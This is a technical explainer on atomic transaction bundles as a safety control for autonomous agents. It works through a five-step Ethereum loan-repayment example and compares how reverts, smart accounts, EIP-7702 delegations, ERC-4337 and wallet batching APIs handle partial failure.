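# Atomic transaction bundles as a safety control for automated agents

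## What an atomic bundle is and what it protects an agent from

An atomic bundle is a set of actions that a computer system applies as a unit, so either every action takes effect or none does. Databases have worked this way since the 1970s. Blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers keep jointly, enforce the same rule on payments and trades. The rule can also serve as a safety control for agents. These are programs, often built around a language model, that choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one.

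Suppose an agent needs five actions to finish a job and fails after the second. If the actions were separate, the first two remain in effect, and somebody has to work out what to do about this partial state. If all five were in one atomic bundle, the system undoes the first two (a revert, in blockchain terms) and the job is back where it started.

### Accounts, transactions and fees

Ethereum, the blockchain that hosts much of the lending and trading discussed here, keeps a record, called the state, of every account's balance and the data stored by programs on the network. An account is either externally owned, meaning that whoever holds its private key (a secret number) controls it, or a contract account, which is controlled by its own code, called a smart contract. Exchanges and lenders can be smart contracts.

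*Mastering Ethereum, 2nd Edition* (Parisi, Mazza and colleagues, 2025) describes transactions as signed messages, and as the only things that can change Ethereum's state or set a contract running. Signing combines a message with a private key so that anyone can check that the key's holder approved it. Ethereum's developer guide, *Transactions*, lists what the message holds: the sender, the recipient, the amount, data that tell a contract which function to run, a counter that numbers the account's transactions, and limits on the fee. The guide describes an externally owned account as one that a human manages, but the network cannot check this, because a program with the key produces the same signature as a person would.

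A signed transaction joins a pool of pending ones. A validator, one of the computers that maintain the ledger, selects it for a block, a group of transactions in a fixed order. The block later becomes final, after which, according to *Transactions*, only an attack costing many billions of dollars could change it. The sender pays for each unit of gas, a measure of the computation used. A plain transfer uses 21,000 units, so at 200 gwei a unit (a gwei is a billionth of an ether, Ethereum's currency) it costs 0.0042 ether.

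Ethereum applies each transaction in full or not at all. One transaction can call a contract that calls several others, and any of them can force a failure with an instruction that stops execution and rolls back the state changes made so far (Beregszaszi and Mushegian, 2017). Some blockchains are designed differently. A tutorial by RareSkills gives an example from the Internet Computer, a blockchain whose contracts are called canisters. A function raises a stored number to 1, calls another canister, and then always crashes. The number is still 1 because a function that calls another canister runs in separate stages, and the crash does not undo the earlier one.

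Even on Ethereum, atomicity is guaranteed only within a single transaction. An ordinary account makes one call per transaction, so an agent whose plan needs five calls sends five transactions, and some can succeed while others fail. To protect the whole plan, all five calls have to go into one transaction. Some wallets can do this. The documentation of Base, a network that settles on Ethereum, describes an "atomic" capability under which everything in a batch must succeed or fail together.

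### Where the idea comes from

The all-or-nothing rule is about three decades older than blockchains. Early database designers had to let many people work on the same data at once. A user might change several records, discover that the first input was wrong, and want to undo everything after a colleague had already acted on the changed records. In *Principles of Transaction-Oriented Database Recovery* (1983), Haerder and Reuter credited Bjork and Davies with the first thorough study of the problem, in 1973, and Eswaran and colleagues with simplifying the idea in 1976 into something a database could enforce. The idea got the name "transaction" at that point.

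Jim Gray developed much of the locking and recovery machinery that made transactions practical. Haerder and Reuter list four recovery jobs from his 1978 work: undo a single transaction that has aborted, undo all incomplete transactions after a crash, redo finished transactions whose results had not yet reached the disk, and rebuild a destroyed database from an old copy. They also cite Gray for an estimate that 3 percent of all transactions ended abnormally, so recovery was needed routinely.

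In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) traced the idea of a transaction to contract law. Parties negotiate, then an act binds them all at once. If they distrust each other, they appoint an escrow officer to coordinate it. His example is a wedding, where the minister asks both parties before pronouncing them married. He drew three properties from this: a transaction obeys the rules of the system (consistency), happens for everyone or for no one (atomicity), and stays in effect once committed (durability). He distinguished "real" actions, such as a cash dispenser paying out, which no system can undo.

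Gray also pointed out that a programmer can deliberately use the undo machinery to abandon a transaction when the input or the state of the system looks bad. This requires no extra machinery, since undo must already exist to handle crashes. The case for atomic bundles as a safety control rests largely on this ability to perform actions, check their results, and then undo them.

Haerder and Reuter added isolation to Gray's three properties, which means that other users must not see a transaction's intermediate changes while it runs. The four properties are now known by their initials, ACID. The standard example is a transfer between two bank accounts. The program subtracts an amount from one balance, adds it to the other, writes a line in the history and commits. If the machine stops between the subtraction and the addition, the database restores the first balance, so no money is lost.

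Besides the all-or-nothing rule, their definition of atomicity requires that the user "must, whatever happens, know which state he or she is in". People tend to leave out this second requirement, but for an agent it matters at least as much as the first.

### A loan, an agent and five steps

Suppose an account has borrowed 5,800 USDC, a token meant to stay at one US dollar, and has left 4 WETH, a token form of ether, with the lender as collateral. At a price of 2,500 USDC per WETH, the collateral is worth 10,000 USDC.

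The lender does not count the whole 10,000. Aave's *Health Factor*, a guide from a large lending market, gives the rule as a ratio:

health factor = (value of collateral × liquidation threshold) / debt

With a threshold of 80 percent, the account's health factor is 8,000 / 5,800, or about 1.38. Below 1, anyone at all may liquidate the loan: repay part or all of the debt on the borrower's behalf and take collateral of the same value, plus a bonus. For an account with n WETH of collateral and a debt of D, the price fall that brings the ratio down to 1 is

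fall = 1 − D / (0.8 × n × 2,500)

which gives 27.5 percent here. The owner would like more room than that and asks an agent to sell some collateral and pay down the debt. The agent has five steps to take. It withdraws 1 WETH from the lender, approves an exchange to take that WETH, sells it, approves the lender to take the proceeds, and repays. The exchange charges 0.3 percent, so the sale brings in 2,492.5 USDC, if one ignores the effect of the sale itself on the price.

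| After this step | Collateral | Debt (USDC) | Loose in the account | Price fall to liquidation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plan | 4 WETH | 5,800 | nothing | 27.5% |
| Withdraw | 3 WETH | 5,800 | 1 WETH | 3.3% |
| Approve the exchange | 3 WETH | 5,800 | 1 WETH | 3.3% |
| Sell | 3 WETH | 5,800 | 2,492.5 USDC | 3.3% |
| Approve the lender | 3 WETH | 5,800 | 2,492.5 USDC | 3.3% |
| Repay | 3 WETH | 3,307.5 | nothing | 44.9% |

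The finished plan leaves the margin at 44.9 percent, as the owner wanted. But the first step cuts the margin to 3.3 percent, and it stays there until the last step completes. If the agent stops in between, the owner is much worse off than if the agent had done nothing, although on paper the account has lost at most the exchange fee. The owner still has the withdrawn WETH, or the USDC from its sale, but neither counts towards the loan.

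Suppose the agent stops after the withdrawal and the price then falls by 4 percent, to 2,400. The health factor is now 5,760 / 5,800, or 0.993. Under Aave's rules, a liquidator may repay up to half the debt of a loan this size, which is 2,900 USDC. With an assumed bonus of 5 percent, the liquidator takes WETH worth 3,045 USDC. The owner loses 145 USDC, even though the same account holds 1 unused WETH that could have prevented the liquidation. If the price falls by about 8.2 percent, the health factor reaches 0.95 and the liquidator may repay the entire debt. If the agent had not touched the loan, neither fall would have allowed liquidation.

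The owner also can't count on a loan that is open to liquidation going unnoticed. Aave describes liquidation as highly competitive, with people writing bots that watch loans and prices and race to be first. Separate transactions are therefore risky even when all five succeed, because other people's transactions can run between the first and the last, possibly including a price update followed by a liquidation.

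The two approvals can leave behind a different kind of partial state. A token contract lets an exchange take tokens from an account only after the account gives permission, up to a set amount. The permission lasts until the exchange uses it up or the account cancels it. If an agent stops after the second step, it leaves a permission open. That permission has moved no money and the balances look normal, but the exchange's contract can still take 1 WETH weeks or years later. The account could lose that WETH if the contract has a flaw or the agent approved the wrong address. Agents and people often approve an unlimited amount to avoid another approval later, which extends the exposure to any WETH the account may hold in future.

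An atomic bundle runs the five calls as a single transaction. If the sale fails and the bundle reverts, the network also undoes the withdrawal and the approval, and the loan returns to 27.5 percent. If every call succeeds, the loan goes from 27.5 to 44.9 percent, and no liquidator can act in between.

### Why partial state is worse with an agent

All of this could happen to a person clicking through five screens, or to an ordinary script. But a script's programmer decides beforehand what happens on failure. The bank transfer program that Haerder and Reuter print has an error branch that undoes the work, reports that the transfer failed and ends. An agent often has no such branch and instead reads the outcome of its last action and picks another. *Agentic Transaction* (2026), a paper on applying the ACID properties to agents, describes a task as a sequence of steps, each consisting of a context,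 an action and feedback from the environment. The agent uses this feedback to refine its later decisions, so one misreading can affect every decision that follows.

An agent can misread the state of the loan in several ways. If it finds 2,492.5 USDC in the account, it may mistake the money for spare cash and spend it. If it timed out after the withdrawal, it may start again and try to withdraw a second WETH. A prudent lender would refuse, because 2 WETH would support only 4,000 USDC of debt, and the agent may conclude that the plan is impossible and abandon it, leaving the loan at 3.3 percent. If all five steps went through but the last confirmation was lost, starting again succeeds because the smaller debt leaves room for another withdrawal, and the agent sells 2 WETH when the owner wanted to sell one.

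The usual way of recovering a crashed agent can make this worse. Many agent frameworks save checkpoints of the agent's memory and return to the latest one after a failure. *Atomix* (2026), which proposes transactions for agents' tool calls, observes that this restores the memory but does not undo emails, bookings or remote updates. If the loan agent returns to a checkpoint from before the withdrawal, its notes will show 4 WETH of collateral when the lender holds 3. *Atomix* also notes that when agents try several plans in parallel with real tool calls, the plans they drop leave side effects behind. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the interface through which agents call tools, which has no boundary around a whole task where a system could commit the work or roll it back.

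A capable agent can sometimes repair a half-finished sequence better than a script can, because nobody has to foresee what went wrong. It can query the blockchain, see the loose WETH and complete the remaining steps. But the repair takes time, the margin is 3.3 percent until it is done, and the repair is itself a series of steps that can stop halfway. With separate transactions, the agent has to recognise which of six situations it is in (the rows of the table). A bundle leaves only two, though the agent can still confuse them and send the whole bundle again.

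How long a loan stays stranded depends on whether anyone is watching, and companies now sell agent products with the promise that nobody needs to. In June 2026 the crypto exchange Coinbase launched an account for agents that works from assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT. *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (Riley, 2026) reports that an agent with this account can trade on spot and derivatives markets, and that the product also covers payments for data and computing. The user can ask for a single recommendation or give the agent an investment thesis and let it run the strategy alone. Riley does not list borrowing among the functions, so the loan example goes beyond this product. However, Coinbase has given developers tools to give agents wallets since 2024, and an agent that can sign for a wallet can call a lending contract as easily as an exchange.

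Coinbase's main safeguards are a spending limit and the option to confine the agent to a separate portfolio. Both cap how much an agent can lose by trading or paying. Neither would necessarily help with the stranded loan. The dangerous step there was moving 1 WETH from the lender back to its owner, which a spending limit doesn't count as spending.

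## How a revert works and what it leaves behind

Ethereum can undo a half-finished plan because every node, a computer that runs the network's software, saves a copy of the state before it runs a contract's code. Ethereum's executable specification, a Python program that sets out the protocol's rules, gives the exact order of events. The description below follows the version for Osaka, an upgrade that reached the main network on 3 December 2025, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Osaka Mainnet Testing* (2025). The code for a later upgrade, Amsterdam, handles failed calls the same way.

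### Snapshots and nested calls

When a transaction calls a contract, the node takes a snapshot of the state. It then moves any ether sent with the call and runs the contract's code one instruction at a time. If the code finishes normally, the node keeps the changes. If the code fails, the node restores the snapshot, and every balance and stored value goes back to what it was when the call began.

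Contracts can call other contracts, up to a depth limit of 1,024, and each call gets its own snapshot. If an inner call succeeds but the contract that made it fails later, the node restores the older snapshot and the inner call's changes disappear too. When an inner call fails, the node undoes only that call and anything it had called, gives the calling contract a 0 to signal the failure, and resumes the calling contract's code, which determines what happens next. In the loan plan, the node undoes only the failed sale, and the withdrawal stays in effect unless the outer call also fails.

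Beregszaszi and Mushegian proposed the REVERT instruction, which lets a contract abort a call without consuming its unused gas and return an error message. Previously, a contract could abort only by running out of gas or executing an invalid instruction. Both still consume all the gas the call has left and give no reason for the failure.

A revert also deletes event logs, which contracts write so that outside programs can follow what they did. If the top-level call fails, the node discards every log from the transaction. A contract therefore can't log its own failure in a transaction that reverts, and a monitoring program that reads only logs will miss the attempt.

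The network stores a receipt even when a transaction reverts. *EIP-658* (Johnson, 2017) proposed that each receipt carry a status code, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Before REVERT existed, people could recognise a failed transaction because it had used all its gas, but that test no longer worked. The status code covers only the top-level call, and the receipt doesn't include the error message. To find out why a transaction failed, an agent has to ask a node to run it again on the old state.

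### The loan plan with a failed sale

Suppose the loan belongs to a smart account that can make all five calls in one transaction. The account holds 0.05 ether for fees, and its next transaction will have sequence number (nonce) 17. The agent sets a limit of 600,000 gas at 10 gwei a unit, and the sale fails when the transaction has used 350,000 gas. The debt stays at 5,800 USDC because the sale fails before the repayment.

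| Stage | Collateral | Loose in the account | Exchange may take | Next number | Ether for fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transaction | 4 WETH | nothing | nothing | 17 | 0.0500 |
| Node charges the maximum fee | 4 WETH | nothing | nothing | 18 | 0.0440 |
| Withdraw | 3 WETH | 1 WETH | nothing | 18 | 0.0440 |
| Approve the exchange | 3 WETH | 1 WETH | 1 WETH | 18 | 0.0440 |
| Sale fails | 3 WETH | 1 WETH | 1 WETH | 18 | 0.0440 |
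| Account's code reverts | 4 WETH | nothing | nothing | 18 | 0.0440 |
| Node refunds unused gas | 4 WETH | nothing | nothing | 18 | 0.0465 |

If the exchange had already taken the WETH, the node reversed that transfer when the sale failed. The withdrawal and the approval stayed in place until the account's own code reverted. No liquidator could act on the low margin in the middle rows, because a node finishes one transaction before it starts the next. The loan ends at 27.5 percent, where it began, and the owner has paid 0.0035 ether, or 8.75 USDC at the example's price.

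The attempt costs more if the exchange's code runs out of gas. A calling contract always keeps at least 1/64 of its gas when it makes a call, so the account's code could still revert. But the exchange's code would have used nearly all the rest, and the owner would pay almost the full 0.006 ether, about 15 USDC.

### Failures that the bundle ignores

Most Ethereum contracts are written in the programming language Solidity. When a call fails in Solidity, the calling contract normally fails too, and so does each contract above it, up to the first one in the chain. *Expressions and Control Structures*, a chapter of the Solidity manual, explains that the code cannot safely continue because an expected effect did not occur. But programmers can bypass this default, sometimes by accident, and the bundle then continues after a failed step as if the step had worked.

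One way is the low-level call, which sends data to an address without any description of the contract there. If the call fails, it returns "false" and the calling code continues. Smart accounts need such calls because their programmers can't know in advance which contracts an owner will use. MetaMask's *User operation reverted*, a troubleshooting page from a wallet maker, confirms that smart accounts execute their calls this way. A careless version looks like this:

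```
runPlan(calls):
    for each c in calls:
        ok, data = lowLevelCall(c.target, c.input)
        // nothing checks ok or data
```

Suppose this code runs the loan plan and the sale fails. The code ignores the failure, so the withdrawal and the first approval stand. It then approves the lender to take 2,492.5 USDC, which works because an approval doesn't require the account to hold the money. The repayment fails for lack of USDC, and the code ignores that too. The transaction ends with status 1, which means success, but the margin is 3.3 percent, the account holds 1 unsold WETH and both approvals are still open. The agent used a bundle to avoid this partial state.

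The failure would be harder to notice if the account held 3,000 USDC for some other purpose. The repayment would succeed with that money and the loan would look healthy, but the agent would have spent 2,492.5 USDC that the owner had set aside.

A corrected version checks three things:

```
runPlan(calls):
    for each c in calls:
        if c.input is not empty and c.target has no code:
            revert "no contract at this address"
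        ok, data = lowLevelCall(c.target, c.input)
        if not ok:
            revert with data
        if c.returnsTrueOrFalse and data is false:
            revert "call returned false"
```

The first check exists because a low-level call to an account that doesn't exist returns "true". Without it, if a language model invents a contract address or uses one from a different network, the step would do nothing and still count as a success. Plain ether transfers skip this check, since they carry no input and often go to accounts without code.

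The second check passes a failure up, so that the node undoes the earlier calls too.

The last check covers failed token transfers that don't revert. Under ERC-20, the standard that most Ethereum tokens follow, transfers and approvals return "true" or "false", and some tokens signal a failed transfer only by returning "false". The call itself still succeeds, so the node undoes nothing and `ok` is true. Other tokens return nothing when they succeed, so the code rejects an explicit "false" but accepts an empty answer.

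Solidity programmers can also catch a failure with a try/catch statement. The node undoes the failed call, and the calling contract then runs the code in the catch block. The manual's example is a contract that reads a data feed, counts each failure and permanently stops using the feed after ten. It has to catch the failures because reverting each time would erase its count. Catching a failure also suits an optional step, such as collecting a small reward before the main plan, but none of the five loan steps is optional.

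An agent that reads an error message to find out which step failed can easily blame the wrong contract. According to the manual, the message may come from a contract deeper in the chain of calls, or the cause may be a lack of gas.

### What survives a revert

A revert restores only what changed after the snapshot. In the Ethereum Foundation's code for processing a transaction, the node first records the transaction in the block, raises the sender's sequence number and deducts the fee for the full gas limit. Only then does it start the top-level call. After the call it refunds the unused gas, pays the validator and writes the receipt. A failed bundle therefore leaves several things behind:

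- The fee, for all gas used up to the failure. An agent that tries again pays again.
- The used sequence number. This protects the owner, because the network accepts each number only once per account and nobody can submit the same signed transaction a second time.
- The public record of the attempt. Anyone can read which contracts the agent called, how much it wanted to sell and what limits it set. If the agent plans to try again, other traders may know the lowest price it will take.
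- Signatures inside the transaction's data, some of which may still work.
- Anything the agent did off the blockchain, such as an email telling the owner that the debt has fallen, or a note in its own memory that the collateral is now 3 WETH.

A revert can leave behind signatures that still work, which are easy to overlook. Some tokens let an owner grant a permission with a signed message instead of an approval transaction. The token contract keeps a counter so that each message works only once. A revert restores that counter along with the rest of the contract's storage, so the message counts as unused, and a stranger can copy it from the failed transaction and submit it. If the loan agent had approved the lender this way and the repayment had then failed, a stranger could restore the lender's permission to take 2,492.5 USDC. The stranger could not redirect the money, since the message names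 the lender, but the owner would have an open permission without knowing it. An expiry time in the message limits how long it can be used.

### Delegations that outlast a failed transaction

*EIP-7702* (Buterin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) lets ordinary Ethereum accounts run several calls in one transaction. The owner signs an authorization that names a contract, and from then on the account runs that contract's code as its own, an arrangement called a delegation. One transaction can carry both the authorization and the calls, so an agent could convert an ordinary account and run the whole loan plan at once.

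If the plan fails, the delegation stays. The node processes authorizations after it raises the sender's sequence number and before it takes the snapshot, and the proposal explicitly rules out rolling them back. The loan returns to 27.5 percent, but the account keeps running the newly delegated code until the owner signs another authorization, either for different code or for the zero address, which clears the delegation. The delegated code has unrestricted access to the account, so if the agent chose a flawed or malicious contract, the account remains exposed to it after the revert.

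Buterin and colleagues deliberately made delegations permanent. Their first draft cleared the code at the end of each transaction, but they expected this would lead some people to treat the feature as a scripting tool when they should be moving to full smart wallets.

An agent can also miscount sequence numbers. An accepted authorization raises the signer's number by one, on top of the increase for the transaction itself. If the account in the loan example signs both, the transaction raises its number from 17 to 18 and the authorization raises it to 19. After a failure, an agent that assumes the next number is 18 will sign a transaction that the network rejects.

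A mistake in the authorization does more harm. The authorization has to contain the number 18, because the node checks it after the first increase. If the agent writes 17, the node skips the authorization and continues with the rest of the transaction. An account that was never delegated before has no code, so a call to it succeeds without doing anything. The receipt shows status 1 although none of the five loan calls ran. A contributor to the proposal's forum thread, *EIP-7702: Set EOA account code*, noted more generally that inclusion in a block does not prove that a delegation was valid. The agent has to check the account's code to see whether the delegation took effect.

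### Operations that fail inside a successful transaction

*ERC-4337* is an Ethereum standard for smart accounts. The user signs an object called a UserOperation instead of a transaction. A third party, the bundler, collects operations from different users and sends them in one transaction to a shared contract, the EntryPoint. The EntryPoint first checks that every account accepts its operation and can pay for it, then executes the operations one after another.

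If the loan plan is one of these operations and the sale fails, the account's code reverts and the loan is undone. The revert stops at the EntryPoint because, as MetaMask explains, the EntryPoint runs the account's code through a low-level call. The EntryPoint then continues with the next operation. Without this separation, one user's failure would undo everyone else's operations and leave the bundler unpaid. Because the outer transaction still succeeds, its receipt shows status 1 even though the agent's operation failed.

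An agent that checks only that receipt will believe that it has repaid part of the loan. The all-or-nothing rule has held, but Haerder and Reuter also require that the user know which state he or she is in, and the agent doesn't. The EntryPoint records the result of each operation in an event log. According to Startale, a company that provides tools for smart accounts, `success: false` in this log means that the operation's own call reverted. The log survives the revert because the EntryPoint writes it outside the failed call. Agents can also request a receipt for the single operation, using separate commands that Ethereum's *ERC-7769* defines because the ordinary ones don't suit UserOperations.

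The EntryPoint still charges for the gas a failed operation used, and sometimes for gas it didn't use. When at least 40,000 units of the execution gas limit remain, it also charges for 10 percent of the remainder. If an operation with a limit of 600,000 units fails after using 350,000, this adds 25,000 units to the charge.

Outsiders can sometimes make an operation fail. *Improving UserOperation Execution Safety in EntryPoint v0.9* describes an attacker who sees a signed operation before it runs. Many contracts lock themselves while they are running so that nobody can call them again halfway through. The attacker triggers this lock on the contract that the operation needs, then submits the operation from inside the same transaction. The operation reverts and its account still pays for the gas, but the revert protects the rest of the account.

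Whether the signed operation can run again depends on which part failed. The EntryPoint keeps sequence numbers for operations and checks them before execution. If only the agent's operation fails, its number stays used. If the whole outer transaction reverts, the node restores the EntryPoint's storage, including that number, so a bundler can submit the same operation later. If the agent has signed a replacement in the meantime, both could execute and sell 2 WETH in total. The replacement should carry the same number as the original so that only one of them can take effect. ERC-4337 allows an account to keep several independent series of numbers, and an agent that starts a new series for its second attempt loses this protection.

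### Solana's simpler rule

On Solana, another large blockchain, a transaction holds one or more instructions, and if any of them fails, the network undoes them all. Solana's documentation states that the sender still pays the fee, which starts at 5,000 lamports per signature, or 0.000005 SOL (the network's currency). According to the Solana Cookbook, an error from any instruction ends the transaction immediately, so it can't continue past a failed instruction as the carelessly written Solidity code did. An instruction that reports success without doing what the agent wanted would not stop the transaction.

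A signed Solana transaction normally expires after 150 blocks, about 30 seconds, unless the sender uses a special feature for signing offline. An ordinary Ethereum transaction has no such time limit, so one that has not yet reached a block can still take effect as long as its sequence number remains unused.

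## Choosing which steps to bundle and what enforces the bundle

When one step in a bundle fails, the revert also undoes the steps that worked. Owners want this when the steps depend on each other. When they don't, one failure needlessly undoes useful work, so someone has to decide which steps belong together. The owner also has to choose what enforces the bundle. On some blockchains the network itself enforces the all-or-nothing rule, on Ethereum contract code usually does, and one common arrangement relies on a promise from the firms that assemble blocks.

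### A rule for grouping steps

A bundle should contain the smallest set of steps that must run together to preserve one invariant. An invariant is a statement that must be true whenever the agent might stop or an outsider might act. It can be false partway through a bundle because nobody can act at that point.

For the loan, the invariant could be that the price would have to fall by at least 27.5 percent before anyone could liquidate, and that no contract holds an unused permission to take tokens. The groups can be found by listing the steps in order and checking after each one whether the invariant would hold if the agent never acted again. One bundle can end and the next can begin wherever it would hold. In the loan plan, this check fails from the withdrawal until the repayment, so all five steps go into one bundle.

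Suppose the owner wants to sell 2 WETH in two rounds. The first round raises the margin from 27.5 to 44.9 percent. The second leaves 2 WETH of collateral against a debt of 815 USDC, a margin of 79.6 percent. The invariant holds between the rounds, so each round should be its own bundle. If the second sale then fails, the margin stays at 44.9 percent, whereas a single bundle of ten calls would have returned it to 27.5 percent.

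The order of the steps also affects whether they need a bundle. If the account already held 2,492.5 USDC in spare cash, the agent could repay first, which raises the margin to 58.7 percent, and then withdraw 1 WETH, which lowers it to 44.9 percent. It would sell the WETH last to replace the cash. The margin never drops below where it started, so these steps don't need a bundle to protect the loan. But if the owner also requires that cash to stay in reserve, the invariant is false from the repayment until the sale, and the steps need a bundle again. Applying the rule is mostly a matter of writing down what the owner wants to protect.

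*EIP-8141* (Buterin, lightclient and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a new kind of Ethereum transaction, recommends atomic batches for a similar situation, in which a sequence of calls is only meaningful if all of them succeed. Its example is an approval followed by a swap. Without the batch, a failed swap could leave an open permission like the one in the loan plan.

### What each extra step costs

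A single plan rarely exceeds the gas limit. Ethereum limits a transaction to 16,777,216 gas, enough for 27 plans like the loan plan, which has a limit of 600,000. An agent that manages loans for thirty customers could not fit all thirty plans in one transaction, but it has no reason to try under the grouping rule, since each loan has its own invariant.

Extra steps make a bundle more likely to fail. If each step fails 2 percent of the time, independently of the others, a bundle of five succeeds 90.4 percent of the time and a bundle of ten 81.7 percent. Real failures are rarely independent, because one price movement can make several trades fail at once, but an unrelated step still adds its own ways to fail. For example, if a bundle both claims a reward and repays a loan, a reward program that has run out of money could block the repayment.

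A comparison of fees alone often favours adding a step to the bundle, but it leaves out the time that the loan spends at 27.5 percent when it could have been at 44.9. Each separate transaction has a fixed cost of 21,000 gas, which is about 0.53 USDC in the loan example. Bundling an unrelated sixth step that fails 2 percent of the time wastes about 0.30 USDC on average, even if each failure costs the full fee of 15 USDC. An agent that only minimises fees would therefore include the step.

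Long bundles are also harder to review. The reviewer, whether a person or a second program, sees a list of calls with addresses and amounts, and an unlimited approval is easier to miss among ten calls than among five. The reviewer can also only accept or reject the whole bundle, so blocking one bad call also blocks the repayment. It helps to have the agent submit a one-sentence purpose with each bundle. "Sell 1 WETH of collateral and use the proceeds to repay debt" covers all five loan calls, and a call that doesn't fit the sentence probably doesn't belong in the bundle.

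### Six enforcers compared

| Enforcer | Who enforces atomicity | What breaks it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built contract | Every node, by running the contract's code | Code that ignores a failed call; an operator who can replace the code | Read the source code and find out who can change it; force each step to fail in a trial |
| Smart-account batch | Every node, by running the account's code | A batch mode that continues after failures; a plan sent as several operations | Find out which mode the account uses; read the result of the operation itself |
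| Ordinary account upgraded under EIP-7702 | Every node, by running the code that the account delegates to | An authorization that the node skipped; flawed delegated code | Confirm that the account points to the expected contract before sending the plan |
| Solana transaction | The network's own rules | A plan split over several transactions; an instruction that reports success without doing its job | Look for an error in the transaction's status; compare balances |
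| Sui programmable transaction block | The network's own rules | A plan split over several blocks of this kind; a command that reports success without doing its job | Read the status in the transaction's effects; compare balances |
| Builder bundle | The builder and other intermediaries, by promise | A dishonest intermediary; a reorganisation of the chain | Only afterwards, by finding every transaction in the same block, in order and successful |

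A purpose-built contract is a small program that carries out one kind of plan. For the loan, a developer would write a function that withdraws, sells and repays, and the agent would supply only the amount. This suits an agent well because the addresses and the order of the steps are fixed in code that a person has reviewed, so a language model cannot invent an address or add another call. However, the collateral belongs to the owner's account, so the owner normally has to give the contract permission to move it, and that permission remains open between uses.

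A smart-account batch needs no such permission, because the account itself makes the calls. It's also more flexible, since the agent can put any calls in the list. The reviewer then has to check every new list, whereas a purpose-built contract needs one thorough review.

On the Sui blockchain, a single transaction, called a programmable transaction block, contains a list of commands. The network runs them in order, and if any command fails, none of their changes take effect. Contracts on Sui cannot catch a failure and continue, so the careless Solidity loop from the loan example has no equivalent there. A command can also pass its result to the next one, so the USDC from a sale can go straight into the repayment, whereas an ordinary Ethereum batch uses amounts that the agent fixed when it signed.

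The loan is on Ethereum, so the choice is between a purpose-built contract, a smart account and an upgraded ordinary account. All three are sound if their code is sound. None of the six enforcers in the table covers a plan that spans two blockchains.

### How an application asks a wallet for atomicity

Agents often work through a wallet that someone else made, so they can't assume that it runs a list of calls as one transaction. EIP-5792, an Ethereum standard for communication between applications and wallets, gives them a way to ask. (EIP stands for Ethereum Improvement Proposal.) The application first requests the wallet's capabilities. Base lists three possible answers for atomicity:

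- "supported": the wallet executes all calls atomically and contiguously, which means with nobody else's transactions in between.
- "ready": the wallet can switch to atomic execution if the user approves.
- "unsupported": the wallet guarantees neither atomicity nor contiguity.

In MetaMask's wallet, "ready" refers to an upgrade under EIP-7702, according to MetaMask's *wallet_getCapabilities*. The user therefore approves more than a single batch, because the delegation stays in place afterwards, even if the batch fails. An agent that works unattended may also find "ready" when nobody is there to approve the upgrade. The owner should upgrade the account beforehand, after checking the contract it will delegate to, so that the agent finds "supported" instead.

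WalletConnect, a service that links applications to wallets, specifies that wallets report support for atomic bundles separately for each blockchain. An account upgraded on Ethereum may still be an ordinary account on Base, so an agent that moves between the two has to check again.

The application then sends its calls in a request with an `atomicRequired` field. According to MetaMask's *wallet_sendCalls*, the wallet must execute the calls atomically if the field is true, but may execute them one after another without atomicity if it is false.

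A wallet that supports atomic execution may use it even when the field is false, so an agent with the wrong setting could run correctly for months. The fault would appear only when the owner changed wallets or the agent moved to another network. For any group of steps that share an invariant, the field should be true, and the agent should stop if the wallet refuses the request. Resending the same calls with the field set to false would let a wallet that can't execute them atomically run them anyway.

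*EIP-7867* (Wilson, 2025), an extension to the standard, describes how an ordinary account might handle a list of calls. The wallet can send one transaction per block so that it can stop after a failure. Ethereum produces a block about every 12 seconds, so the five loan steps would leave the margin at 3.3 percent for at least 48 seconds, even if nothing went wrong. If the sale failed, the wallet would stop with the withdrawal and the first approval already in effect. The wallet can instead send all five transactions at once, which is faster, but the transactions after a failed sale would still run, as the calls did in the careless Solidity loop.

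In *EIP-5792*, the standard's discussion thread, one contributor objected to letting applications require atomicity, arguing that most Ethereum users had wallets without it and that applications would stop working for them. The contributor also argued that almost any plan that needs atomicity could do without it if the contracts were designed differently. That may be true for a developer who is writing the contracts. An agent that uses an existing lender and exchange can't redesign them, although its owner could commission a contract that combines them.

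### Chain reorganisations, and strict and loose atomicity

Validators sometimes disagree briefly about which block is the latest. When they settle on one version of the chain, nodes that had followed the other version discard its last block or blocks, which is called a chain reorganisation. The discarded transactions may return in a later block, in a different order or with other transactions between them, or not at all.

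Wilson distinguishes two levels of atomicity by what happens in a reorganisation. A strict batch stays atomic through one. A loose batch is atomic unless a reorganisation happens, in which case any number of its calls may end up on the chain, possibly with other people's transactions between them. A third level, "none", guarantees only that the calls appear in order.

How the wallet sends the calls determines whether a reorganisation can separate them. If all five loan calls are in one signed transaction, a reorganisation can move or drop that transaction, but nobody can split it. The wallet can also send five signed transactions to a block builder that agrees to keep them together. After a reorganisation, however, another validator may include the withdrawal in one block and the repayment several blocks later, or leave the repayment out.

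Wilson warns that a reorganisation can change the result of even a strict batch from success to failure, or the reverse. The sale might succeed in the first version of the block but fail in the second because another trader traded first. The whole bundle then reverts, and the loan returns to 27.5 percent after the agent has already seen 44.9. The loan is no worse off than before the bundle, but the agent's notes are wrong. The agent should therefore wait until the block is final, which normally takes about 13 minutes on Ethereum, before it tells the owner that the debt has fallen or does anything else it can't undo.

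The proposal also lets an application choose, for each call, whether a failure undoes the whole batch, stops the batch but keeps the earlier calls, or lets the batch continue with the next call. An agent could use the last setting for the optional reward claim, so that its failure wouldn't stop the repayment. Leaving the claim out of the bundle has the same effect and is easier to review.

Under Wilson's rules for reporting results, a receipt for a failed call doesn't mean the call has failed for good, because the wallet may send it again with a higher gas limit. The wallet must never let the same call succeed twice, but that rule covers only the original batch. If an agent sees the failure and submits the plan as a new batch, both batches could go through. The agent should wait until the wallet reports that the first batch is complete before retrying.

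The proposal's status is "Stagnant", meaning it has had no recent activity, so an agent shouldn't expect a wallet to offer these settings. When a wallet or trading service advertises atomic batches, the owner can still ask whether all the calls are sent in one transaction.

### A flag for atomic batches

*EIP-8141* would build batches into Ethereum itself. Its "frame transaction" is a list of up to 64 frames, each of which is a call to a contract. Some frames check that the sender has authorised the transaction and that someone will pay the fee, and the others carry out the actions the sender wants.

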